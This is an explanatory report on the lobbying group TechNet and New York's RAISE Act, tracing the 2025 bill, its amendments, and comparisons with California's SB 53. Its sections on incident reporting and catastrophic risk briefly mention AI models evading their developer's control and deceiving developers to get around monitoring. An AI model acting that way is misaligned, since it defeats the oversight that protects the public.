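# TechNet and New York's RAISE Act

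## TechNet, the bill New York passed in June 2025, and the governor's power to change it

TechNet is a United States trade association of technology companies that lobbies Congress and all fifty state legislatures. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that puts safety and incident-reporting duties on the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a second bill that rewrote it. Because the two texts differ a good deal, "the June bill" here means the version the legislature passed in 2025, and "the amended Act" means the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

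### TechNet and its members

TechNet's *We are the Voice of American Innovation* describes the association as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives whose companies employ more than five million people. Its *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for New Mexico legislators from October 2025, lists its membership as 100 companies. Most of those companies do not train large AI models, so the RAISE Act would not apply to them.

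A few AI developers belong to TechNet. It announced OpenAI as a new member alongside the data company Scale AI, and later announced Anthropic. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists both undated notices below the appointment of Zoom's Aparna Bawa as chair, and the list appears to run from newest to oldest. Bawa was chair by April 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic had very probably joined before New York voted. Google and Amazon each had an executive on TechNet's Executive Council that spring. Whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI were members in 2025 is unconfirmed.

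MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the June bill to apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta (*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025). So at least three of those five companies were paying TechNet to represent them.

TechNet has a large state operation and reports that in 2025 it worked on 808 bills and its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. The tally doesn't list the bills or define "prevailed", so it doesn't show how TechNet fared in New York. Regional directors do most of the state work. They meet member companies to settle strategy, send them updates on bills and lobby legislators, with help from contract lobbyists in states that TechNet considers a high priority. In 2025 TechNet had eight regional directors, none based in New York. TechNet's staff page *Chris Gilrein* lists New York as the responsibility of its Northeast director,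 who works from Boston and also covers the six New England states.

The New Mexico slides give some idea of what TechNet tells legislators. They begin with useful applications of AI, such as assessing storm damage and choosing cancer treatments, followed by existing technical standards, what other states have done, and the policy principles that TechNet publishes each year. They also record that TechNet ended up neutral on Texas's 2025 AI law, though it still wanted clearer wording. They do not mention the RAISE Act, which was awaiting Hochul's decision at the time.

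Tech:NYC is easily confused with TechNet, but it is a separate organisation, and its statements on the bill are not evidence of what TechNet wanted. It represents New York's technology sector and is led by its president and chief executive, Julie Samuels. On 18 June 2025, Tech:NYC (2025) argued that the RAISE Act "misses the mark" and would impose compliance costs on businesses, especially startups. After Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC thanked her for her leadership.

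### What the June bill required

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared its safety plans to seatbelts and airbags. AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Bores told Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that their behaviour afterwards "didn't add up to those commitments". He described the bill's requirements as compulsory but less demanding than what the companies had promised.

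As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Developers were to price the computing at average US cloud rates and count only the final training run, excluding experiments and abandoned runs. The duties applied to large developers, meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. The bill covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a condition that nearly any online product would meet.

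The bill covered a model only if it passed both tests, so one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of $99 million was exempt, and falling computing prices would have exempted more models over time. Few models were close to being covered in June 2025. Based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) thought in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model that qualified. If so, none of TechNet's confirmed members had a covered model on the day of the vote, and the bill mattered to them because of the models they would train next.

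The June bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled version of a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. MultiState pointed out that developers often make the cheaper versions of their flagship products this way. A company that had only distilled someone else's model for $6 million would not have been a large developer, which the bill defined by $100 million in total spending. In practice, the clause kept large developers from leaving their smaller models out of their safety plans.

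The safety duties all referred to "critical harm". This meant that at least 100 people were killed or seriously injured, or that damage to money or property came to $1 billion or more. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, and only two routes counted:

- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
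- the model acts with no meaningful human intervention, and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

When another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

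The bill required large developers to implement and publish a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, including cybersecurity, and explain in detail how the developer tested for dangers such as misuse, modification by outsiders, or the model evading its developer's control. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. Developers could redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the public copy, but the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could demand a version with only the redactions that federal law requires. Developers also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

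The bill's most demanding clause forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The clause did not refer to the developer's own judgement, so the attorney general could have gone to court over a model that had passed all of the company's tests. MultiState and the AI news site Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, described the clause more narrowly, as a ban on models that the developer itself judges too risky. The bill did not define "unreasonable". "Deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to customers, with exceptions for training, testing and complying with the law.

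Incident reports required much less of a company. A developer had to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division about a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Safety incidents included any known critical harm, as well as four lesser kinds of event if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output), a critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorised use. The report needed only a date, the reason the event qualified and a short description, and Mowshowitz drafted a sample in two sentences.

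Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Private citizens could not sue under it.

### What the sponsors removed before the vote

The bill that passed was considerably narrower than the one its sponsors introduced. Bores's version reached the Assembly on 5 March 2025, according to Open States, a site that tracks state bills. Gounardes's version reached the Senate on 27 March, and the Senate then printed two revisions, A on 3 June and B on 9 June.

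| | First Senate print, 27 March | Print A, 3 June | Print B, 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10m and $30m | $10m and $30m |
| Safety protocol before training, for companies about to become large developers | Yes, with publication | Yes, with a copy to the state | No |
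| Distilled versions of frontier models | All | All | Only above $5m in compute cost |
| Developer's responsibility for harm by another person | If its activities made the harm substantially easier or more likely | Same | Only if a substantial factor, foreseeable and preventable |

The largest loss was the audit requirement. The New York State Senate's first print required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor would report any failures to comply, and the developer would publish the report with redactions. Print A kept these requirements, but print B dropped them three days before the vote, so the state would have to rely on developers' own accounts of their compliance unless the attorney general chose to investigate. MultiState attributed the change to concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits.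 Bores explained the change to the employee protections by saying that existing New York labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

The new fixed caps on fines, $10 million and $30 million, equaled 5 percent and 15 percent of $200 million. They were therefore harsher than the old formula for a developer that had spent less than $200 million on training its frontier models, and more lenient for one that had spent more. For a company with $1 billion in training costs, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million under the March text to $10 million.

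Industry groups had asked for several of these changes. On 12 May eight organisations and one individual signed a joint letter to legislative leaders, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which objected to the annual audits, to fines that rose with a company's computing costs and to developers' liability for other people's misuse. TechNet did not sign it. By 9 June the sponsors had removed the audits, replaced the fines and narrowed the liability. The letter may not have caused these changes, because companies had other ways to comment on the bill. Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies long before introducing the bill, and that some had replied in detail.

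### The vote and the governor's options

Both houses passed print B on 12 June 2025. Mowshowitz's vote counts by party add up to 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, where Republicans voted 24 to 22 in favour and no Democrat voted against.

A margin like that settles less in New York than in most states, because a bill there does not go to the governor as soon as it passes. Legislative leaders have by custom held bills until the governor's office asks for them, although they can send them sooner, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). The office usually reviews a bill before requesting it, and takes longer over controversial ones. Hochul received the June bill on 9 December, 180 days after the vote, according to Open States' *S 6953*.

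Delivery starts a clock. The governor has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by a group that campaigns for open government in the state, sets out three choices: reject the bill, sign it as it stands, or sign it in return for changes. A chapter amendment is the separate bill that makes those changes. It comes about in stages:

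1. The governor's staff negotiate new terms with the leaders of both houses and the bill's sponsors. The talks are closed to the public.
2. The governor signs the original bill and usually outlines the agreed changes in an approval memo, sometimes without the specifics.
3. The legislature introduces the changes as a new bill with its own number, and generally passes it between January and March.
4. The governor signs the new bill. Until then, the original text is the law.

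The legislature is not legally required to pass a chapter amendment it has agreed to with the governor, but Reinvent Albany knew of none that had failed.

People disagree about how much these deals change bills. David Carlucci, a former state senator, wrote in the Rockland County Business Journal that a chapter amendment keeps a bill's core goal and alters only how the state carries it out. Reinvent Albany has seen both minor and major changes. In 2022, Hochul agreed to restore the state comptroller's power to review certain contracts in advance if the threshold rose from $85,000 to $125,000, which observers considered a small change. But the group also warns that governors use chapter amendments to gut popular bills while avoiding the publicity of a veto. Hochul has used them more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven by MultiState's count.

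The months between a bill's passage and the governor's decision give lobbyists who lost the vote a second chance on better terms. They have far fewer people to persuade, and the bargaining is private. The governor can also threaten a veto, so the sponsors may have to choose between a weaker law and none. That threat is credible. The legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until late December to call for the bill and veto it. Supporters can lobby during these months too, but they are defending a bill that has already passed, and opponents can hardly end up worse off than they were at its passage.

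Five days after the June vote, the trade association NetChoice wrote to Hochul asking her to veto the bill (Hedger, 2025, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*). On 23 June, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) raised the possibility that she would sign in exchange for changes. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts in the state worth more than $250,000 during 2025. Transformer found that the group also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of the advertisements supplied a form letter to the governor.

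Two days after the bill reached Hochul, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had proposed replacing its text with a near copy of SB 53, California's law on the same subject. She signed the June bill on 19 December, with an approval memo that BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists as number 76.

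## What TechNet asked for and what the record shows

TechNet has no known public position on the June bill. Web and news searches found no letter, memo, statement or press quotation from it about S6953 or A6453, so it is unconfirmed whether TechNet wanted a veto, amendments or neither. The searches did not cover New York's lobbying filings, hearing testimony or the governor's bill file, where any letter to Hochul would be. TechNet may have lobbied on the bill without publicising it. Any account of what it wanted is therefore an inference from its published principles and letters it signed about similar bills in California.

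TechNet has also commented on a federal bill called the RAISE Act, but that bill concerned immigration and is unrelated to New York's law.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a letter TechNet sent to the White House on 27 October 2025, while the June bill awaited Hochul's decision. The letter, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), answered a request for comments from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In it, TechNet asked the federal government to seek a moratorium on state legislation about the development of frontier models until national standards exist. The June bill was legislation of that kind, but in that request TechNet did not name New York or say whether the moratorium should cover bills that a legislature had already passed. TechNet also left states some room to regulate high-risk consumer products where existing law has a clear gap.

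The letter shows that by that autumn TechNet did not want states to regulate frontier models. It is weaker evidence of what TechNet told anyone in Albany, because a group that would prefer no state law can still negotiate the wording of one. Bores and Gounardes had already publicly opposed a federal block on state AI laws, in a statement that the New York State Senate posted in May.

### TechNet's principles and its California letters

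TechNet publishes separate principles for its state and federal lobbying. Its *2025 State Policy Principles* (2025), online by February 2025, are the better guide to what it would have wanted from New York. TechNet opposes "shutdown" requirements in its *2025 Federal Policy Principles* (2025), but not in the AI section of the state document. The federal document dates from September, after the legislature voted on the RAISE Act but before Governor Hochul acted on it.

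The California letters show how TechNet applies such principles to an actual bill. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, organised a letter from eight associations opposing the bill outright (CalChamber 2024), and Dylan Hoffman signed for TechNet. The signatories called the requirement a catch-22 because a developer has to train a model to test it.

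SB 53 followed in 2025 and relied mainly on disclosure. TechNet, CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) took the softer position of "oppose unless amended" in a joint letter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces the letter at length. By then the bill no longer required independent audits, and its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The associations welcomed the improvements and asked for further ones.

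The June bill fell between SB 1047 and SB 53. It did not require safety tests before training or certificates under penalty of perjury, and it created no new regulator. TechNet had attacked all three provisions in SB 1047. But the June bill's fines were much larger than SB 53's, its usual reporting deadline was shorter, and it could forbid a company to deploy a model at all. TechNet's record in California is equally consistent with requesting a veto and requesting amendments.

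### Principles that the June bill already met

TechNet opposes private lawsuits in both sets of principles and wants state agencies to handle enforcement. The June bill matched both positions.

The bill's annual outside audit would have plainly conflicted with TechNet's position, but the sponsors dropped it on 9 June. In its state principles, TechNet asks legislators to rely on self-certification wherever possible and to let each company decide whether it needs outside help to assess its risks. TechNet gives its reasons in the federal document. It considers mandatory audits "premature" until technical standards exist, and warns that they could lead to security threats, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate reports. The June bill still required detailed test records, which would have helped an auditor, but it did not require developers to hire one.

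There is a good argument against waiting for settled standards, which could take a long time, and California's expert working group on frontier models emphasised independent evaluation of developers' safety measures. *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed successor to the law that would require independent, state-licensed audits.

A "shutdown" requirement would make developers include a way to switch a model off completely. TechNet objects that it would discourage companies from building on other developers' models, since their products would stop working if the model were shut down, and that it would distort international competition. The June bill contained no such requirement. Its ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk came closest, because the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it. A direct conflict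 may still arise, because Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the governor said the state could require an AI "kill switch".

The June bill also matched TechNet's view on whistleblowers, although the state principles have no separate item on AI whistleblowers. In California, TechNet and its co-signers argued that existing whistleblower law covered AI companies and that one industry should not have its own rules. Bores gave much the same reason for removing the employee protections from his bill.

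### Principles where the fit is unclear

TechNet wants legislators to assign each duty to a specific role in the AI "value chain", which runs from the developer that trains a model, through companies that adapt it or build products on it, to the user. The June bill assigned its duties to large developers, so it was clear who owed them. But in California, TechNet complained that such bills put too much responsibility on the developer. In 2024, CalChamber and the other signatories argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. In 2025, TechNet and its two allies asked that a developer's obligations end once an unrelated company had substantially modified the model.

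The June bill partly met TechNet's requests. It limited a developer's responsibility for other people's acts to foreseeable, preventable harm, which came close to satisfying the 2025 state principle against liability for "unknown or unforeseen circumstances". TechNet also wanted that responsibility to end once a model was modified, but the bill required developers to describe how they tested for the risks of modification. Some opponents overstated the clause's reach. CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control, but under the text that passed, a developer with no means of preventing a harm would have had a good defence.

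Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. In its state principles, TechNet asks only that companies not have to publish proprietary information, and the June bill allowed redactions for that purpose. But state officials could demand a fuller copy of a company's written protocol. In its federal principles, TechNet opposes giving regulators "unfettered access to proprietary AI models", but a protocol is not a model, so it remains unclear whether that objection applies.

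TechNet's comments on SB 53 suggest that it would have objected anyway. It and its co-signers said that letting developers redact sensitive information was a poorer safeguard than not asking for it. They also worried that hackers or foreign governments could steal risk assessments from the state emergency office that received them. New York's homeland security division would have been a similar target if it had collected unredacted protocols. The case for collecting them is that officials cannot judge a safety plan if its most important parts are blacked out.

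The bill's ban on risky deployments is harder to match to TechNet's position. TechNet accepts restrictions on specific uses of AI that carry a clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm, or where there is a demonstrable threat to national security. The June bill's definition of critical harm was narrow enough to meet that standard, but the ban applied to a whole model rather than to particular uses, and the bill did not define "unreasonable risk". TechNet asks for precise definitions, and in 2024 it criticized similar phrases in SB 1047, including "reasonable margin for safety", as too vague to follow.

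It is also unclear which companies TechNet thinks a frontier AI law should cover. SB 1047 used the same threshold as the June bill, 10^26 operations. TechNet's side predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and said that size was a poor measure of danger because a small model could be riskier than a large one. When SB 53 limited its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, TechNet and its allies objected that this left out small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

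That argument is surprising from an association that asks legislators, in its federal principles, to consider the effect on small businesses, and that has startups among its members. TechNet may have made it sincerely, or may have made it to weaken the case for the bill. In New York, the argument would have counted against the $100 million cost test, and the clause on distilled models addressed it only for large developers.

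### Principles that the June bill breached

The clearest conflict was over penalties. TechNet wants damages limited to actual, demonstrated harm, and it wants a "right to cure", a period in which a company can fix a violation before the state punishes it. The June bill had no cure period and let the attorney general seek a fine even if nobody had been harmed.

TechNet seems to feel strongly about penalties, since it and its co-signers called SB 53's maximum of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. New York's maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But a fine has to be large to matter to a company that spends $100 million on training, and actual fines under the bill could be lower than the maximums. Allowing time to correct violations also makes little sense for a duty such as reporting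 an incident within 72 hours, because a late report may already have caused damage.

Incident reporting was the other conflict. TechNet's 2025 AI principles don't cover it, but in its 2025 cybersecurity principles TechNet asks that companies report an incident only when they are "reasonably certain" it has occurred. For data breaches, TechNet wants them to report to a single state agency. The June bill's reporting deadline ran from when a developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened, and the bill required reports to two offices. It also covered events that had raised the risk of critical harm without causing any.

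SB 1047 used similar wording to cover a model that acted on its own in an unsafe way. In their 2024 letter, CalChamber and its co-signers complained that the bill never defined "unsafe" and that the developer of an open-source model, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor every use of it. In 2025 TechNet's side found even SB 53's fifteen-day deadline, five times as long as New York's, inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then.

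Most of these complaints have a reasonable answer in the June bill. The reports it required were short enough that a developer could file one long before understanding the cause of an incident, and it did not require anyone to monitor every copy of a model. It is fairer to complain that some of the incident definitions were vague.

### Wording that appeared only in 2026

TechNet was still drafting its next set of state principles in October 2025, so their new wording is poor evidence of what it wanted in June. TechNet's *2026 State Policy Principles* (2026) added that any AI legislation should "explicitly protect trade secrets". It extended TechNet's objection to developer liability to cover "subsequent modifications" of a model, the point TechNet had pressed on SB 53. Its narrower position on cyber incidents is now that a company should report one only after it "has determined" that one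 occurred.

A new safe harbour, or protection from liability, would have changed the June bill more than any of these. TechNet's 2025 version covered companies that tested their systems and fixed bias or other problems. The 2026 version adds companies that publish clear testing and mitigation policies and comply with them. Under the June bill, a developer could fully follow its published protocol and still break the ban on risky deployments. TechNet's safe harbour might have protected that developer from liability.

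TechNet's federal agenda, posted in January 2026, keeps the 2025 wording on shutdowns and audits and adds an explicit call for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### The other opponents and the supporters' replies

Several associations openly opposed the bill, but TechNet is noticeably absent from their letters. CCIA had joined the letter of 12 May 2025. After the vote, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association each followed NetChoice in asking Hochul for a veto. NetChoice's Hedger argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on the wrong party. In separate comments, CCIA (2025) objected that the bill did not allow liability waivers, and thought this would particularly harm open-source AI.

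Other groups had tried to stop the bill before it passed. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) addressed print A and is dated 9 June, the day the sponsors replaced that version with print B, which removed the audits. The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislative leaders the next day on behalf of open-source developers. In a memo obtained by City & State New York (2025), the American Innovators Network professed support for regulating "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but said that the RAISE Act and other bills went much too far. That network and NetChoice were still lobbying in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

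TechNet had made many of these arguments in California, often alongside CCIA. But it may not have shared CCIA's wish for a veto, since the two associations have different members, and TechNet had a reason to be careful if its own members disagreed. It might equally have written privately, or left New York to groups already busy there.

TechNet had made no public statement for the bill's supporters to answer, so they replied to the industry in general. Bores's main argument was that companies had not kept their own voluntary commitments. That is relevant to TechNet's preference for self-certification, because a company that certifies itself can lower its standards without telling anyone. Encode Justice, an AI advocacy group, was on the opposite side from TechNet in California as a sponsor of SB 53, but there is no known exchange between them over the New York bill.

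In December a group of parents, some of whom blamed chatbots and social media for their children's deaths, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) accuses some of the largest AI companies of fighting "even the most basic AI safety requirements". The letter was politically powerful, but the June bill focused on catastrophes and would have done little about the harms these parents had suffered.

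### Where member companies differed from TechNet

At least one AI developer in TechNet publicly disagreed with it about this kind of law. Anthropic, very probably a member by then, supported California's SB 53, while TechNet opposed it unless amended. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. It thought the bill would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Without such requirements, it argued, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes.

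Anthropic also disagreed with TechNet about small developers. It thought it appropriate to exempt them because they were less likely to build powerful models, while TechNet wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk, regardless of who made it. OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. They may have been content to let their associations represent them.

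It is unconfirmed what any of these companies wanted Hochul to do with the June bill. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only a partial guide to its position, because it praised that bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. The June bill's safety protocols and incident reports resembled what Anthropic had endorsed in California, but its ban on risky deployments went further, and Anthropic might well have sided with TechNet on that.

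## How the signed and amended law compares with TechNet's positions

The amended Act is closer than the June bill to TechNet's stated positions on fines, model releases and incident reports, but further from them on registration and the state's power to write new rules. No public evidence connects TechNet to any of these changes, and most of them came from California's SB 53, which Governor Hochul used as her template.

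### From the redline to the amended Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), so Hochul had a finished law to copy when the June bill reached her on 9 December. That day she sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill. Two people who had seen it told the journalist Issie Lapowsky, for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* (2025), that it replaced the whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. One source saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill, because California already imposed the same rules on the large developers.

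*Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that the two sides at first seemed to be at a stalemate, with Hochul treating her redline as a best offer and legislators refusing to accept it. Legislators then won back several points. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53, and the state would set up a new oversight office. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they "approach" risks, while New York's text requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Legislators did not recover the ban on risky releases or the coverage test based on training costs.

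Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. TechNet also asks for precise definitions, but so do most groups that oppose a regulatory bill. The objection had some basis, since the June bill never defined "unreasonable risk". Hochul could have addressed it by adding definitions, but she replaced the text instead.

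Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and it passed its second house on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the June bill's text and set the start date at 1 January 2027. The June bill had been due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so its stricter rules were apparently in force for eight days. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce them.

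### Provision by provision

The amended Act's terms in the table come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. TechNet's positions come from its published principles and the California letters it signed, none of which discusses the RAISE Act. The last column shows whether the amended Act is closer to TechNet's position than the June bill was.

| Provision | June bill | Amended Act | TechNet's documented position | Change |
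|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | More than $100m spent in total on training frontier models | More than $500m in annual revenue for the full duties; lighter duties for any other developer of a frontier model | Cover models according to their risk; objected to SB 53's $500m revenue test | Further |
| Release ban | No release that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None | No blanket bans; restrict only specific uses with a demonstrated risk | Nearer |
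| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1bn | No figure; wants precise definitions and clearly demonstrated risk | Further |
| Outside audits | None | None | Opposed | Unchanged |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to two offices, including some events that only raised the risk of harm | Within 72 hours, to one office, mostly for events that caused harm | Report once an incident is reasonably certain; one agency for data breaches; found 15 days inflexible | Nearer |
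| Maximum fines | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | Called $1m excessive; wants time to correct violations | Nearer |
| Private lawsuits | None | None | Opposed | Unchanged |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | No "AI registry" | Further |
| Rulemaking | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules | New AI powers only where existing ones are "demonstrably inadequate" | Further |

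Removing the release ban is the amended Act's largest move toward TechNet's positions. A large developer must now write, publish and comply with its own "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. As Lapowsky pointed out about the redline, the Act does not stop a company from releasing a model that has failed its safety tests. The company would break the law only if its own framework ruled out the release, or if it misled people about the risk. This arrangement is close to the safe harbour in TechNet's 2026 principles.

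The amendments kept the deadline for reporting incidents but changed which incidents developers must report. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, a theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to tell New York until somebody was hurt as a result. The only reportable event that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

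TechNet would probably welcome that narrowing, since it objects to reports about suspected or threatened cyber incidents. But the 72 hours can still start before a company is certain an incident has occurred, once it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The amended Act also added a 24-hour deadline for developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

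The lower harm threshold matters less than it appears to in the table. The June bill's definition of critical harm determined which models a company could not release, while the amended Act's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what developers must write about and report. The new definition is also more precise in some respects. The harm must come from a single incident, and the Act lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft instead of referring to crimes generally. Information that is publicly available elsewhere does not count. But the amended Act also adds a third way a model could cause catastrophic harm, which is by evading the control of its developer or user.

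On coverage, the amended Act adopted the revenue test that TechNet had criticised in California. Computing that a developer later uses for fine-tuning also counts towards the 10^26 threshold. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, therefore advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

The sponsors removed annual audits and employee protections from the bill before the June vote, so TechNet's side gained nothing on audits from the governor's negotiations. Cooley mistakenly credits the chapter amendment with removing both provisions. An earlier analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also mistakenly listed the audit as part of the law that Hochul signed.

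The amended Act drops the state's right to demand a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety protocol and only requires developers to keep the unredacted material for five years. Large developers must instead send the new office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

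The amended Act also lets the office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. TechNet asks states for this kind of arrangement, in which compliance with one law satisfies another that is similar in scope and effect.

### A developer that spent $150 million on training

A company would have very different obligations under the two texts if it earned $200 million a year and had spent $150 million on the final training run of one model, using more than 10^26 operations.

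Under the June bill, this company is a large developer because it has trained a model that cost more than $100 million and its total spending also exceeds $100 million. It must publish a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and report incidents within 72 hours. If the attorney general thinks its model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, she can ask a court to block the release. A first violation could cost the company up to $10 million, or 5 percent of its annual revenue.

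Under the amended Act, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is below $500 million. It must still:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; and
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

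A frontier developer that is not large does not need a safety framework, and it does not have to register, pay the fee or submit risk summaries. It has three remaining duties, but the attorney general cannot fine it under the Act for ignoring them, because the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. Other state laws might still allow a case against it.

If the company had instead divided its spending equally between two models, neither would have cost more than $100 million, so the June bill would not have covered the company. The amended Act has no cost test and would impose the lighter duties if either model used more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation could owe the full duties.

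The amended Act mostly exempts this kind of developer, which TechNet and its allies did not want California to exempt. The exemption may be a reasonable way to protect young companies from paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on how much its developer earns.

### Where New York stayed stricter than California

The clearest difference between New York's law and California's is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, although both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for violations after the first, while California caps the fine for every violation at $1 million.

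California has no equivalent of New York's registration system, which requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating. The statement must give the developer's business names, office addresses and contacts, and name certain owners. For a privately held company, these include everyone who owns at least 5 percent or did so in the previous five years. New York also requires large developers to share the cost of running the new office.

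The rulemaking power could matter most. New York's office can adopt regulations to implement the Act, and it can consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as making developers send it their frameworks. Neither Cooley nor Davis Wright Tremaine found a comparable power in SB 53. The Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department may seek a similar leading role on AI. A company satisfied with the Act today could therefore face additional requirements without another vote in the legislature.

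California's SB 53 has two whistleblower provisions that the amended Act lacks. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks and report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. SB 53 also took effect a year earlier, on 1 January 2026, so companies that already comply with it have done much of the work needed to comply with New York's law.

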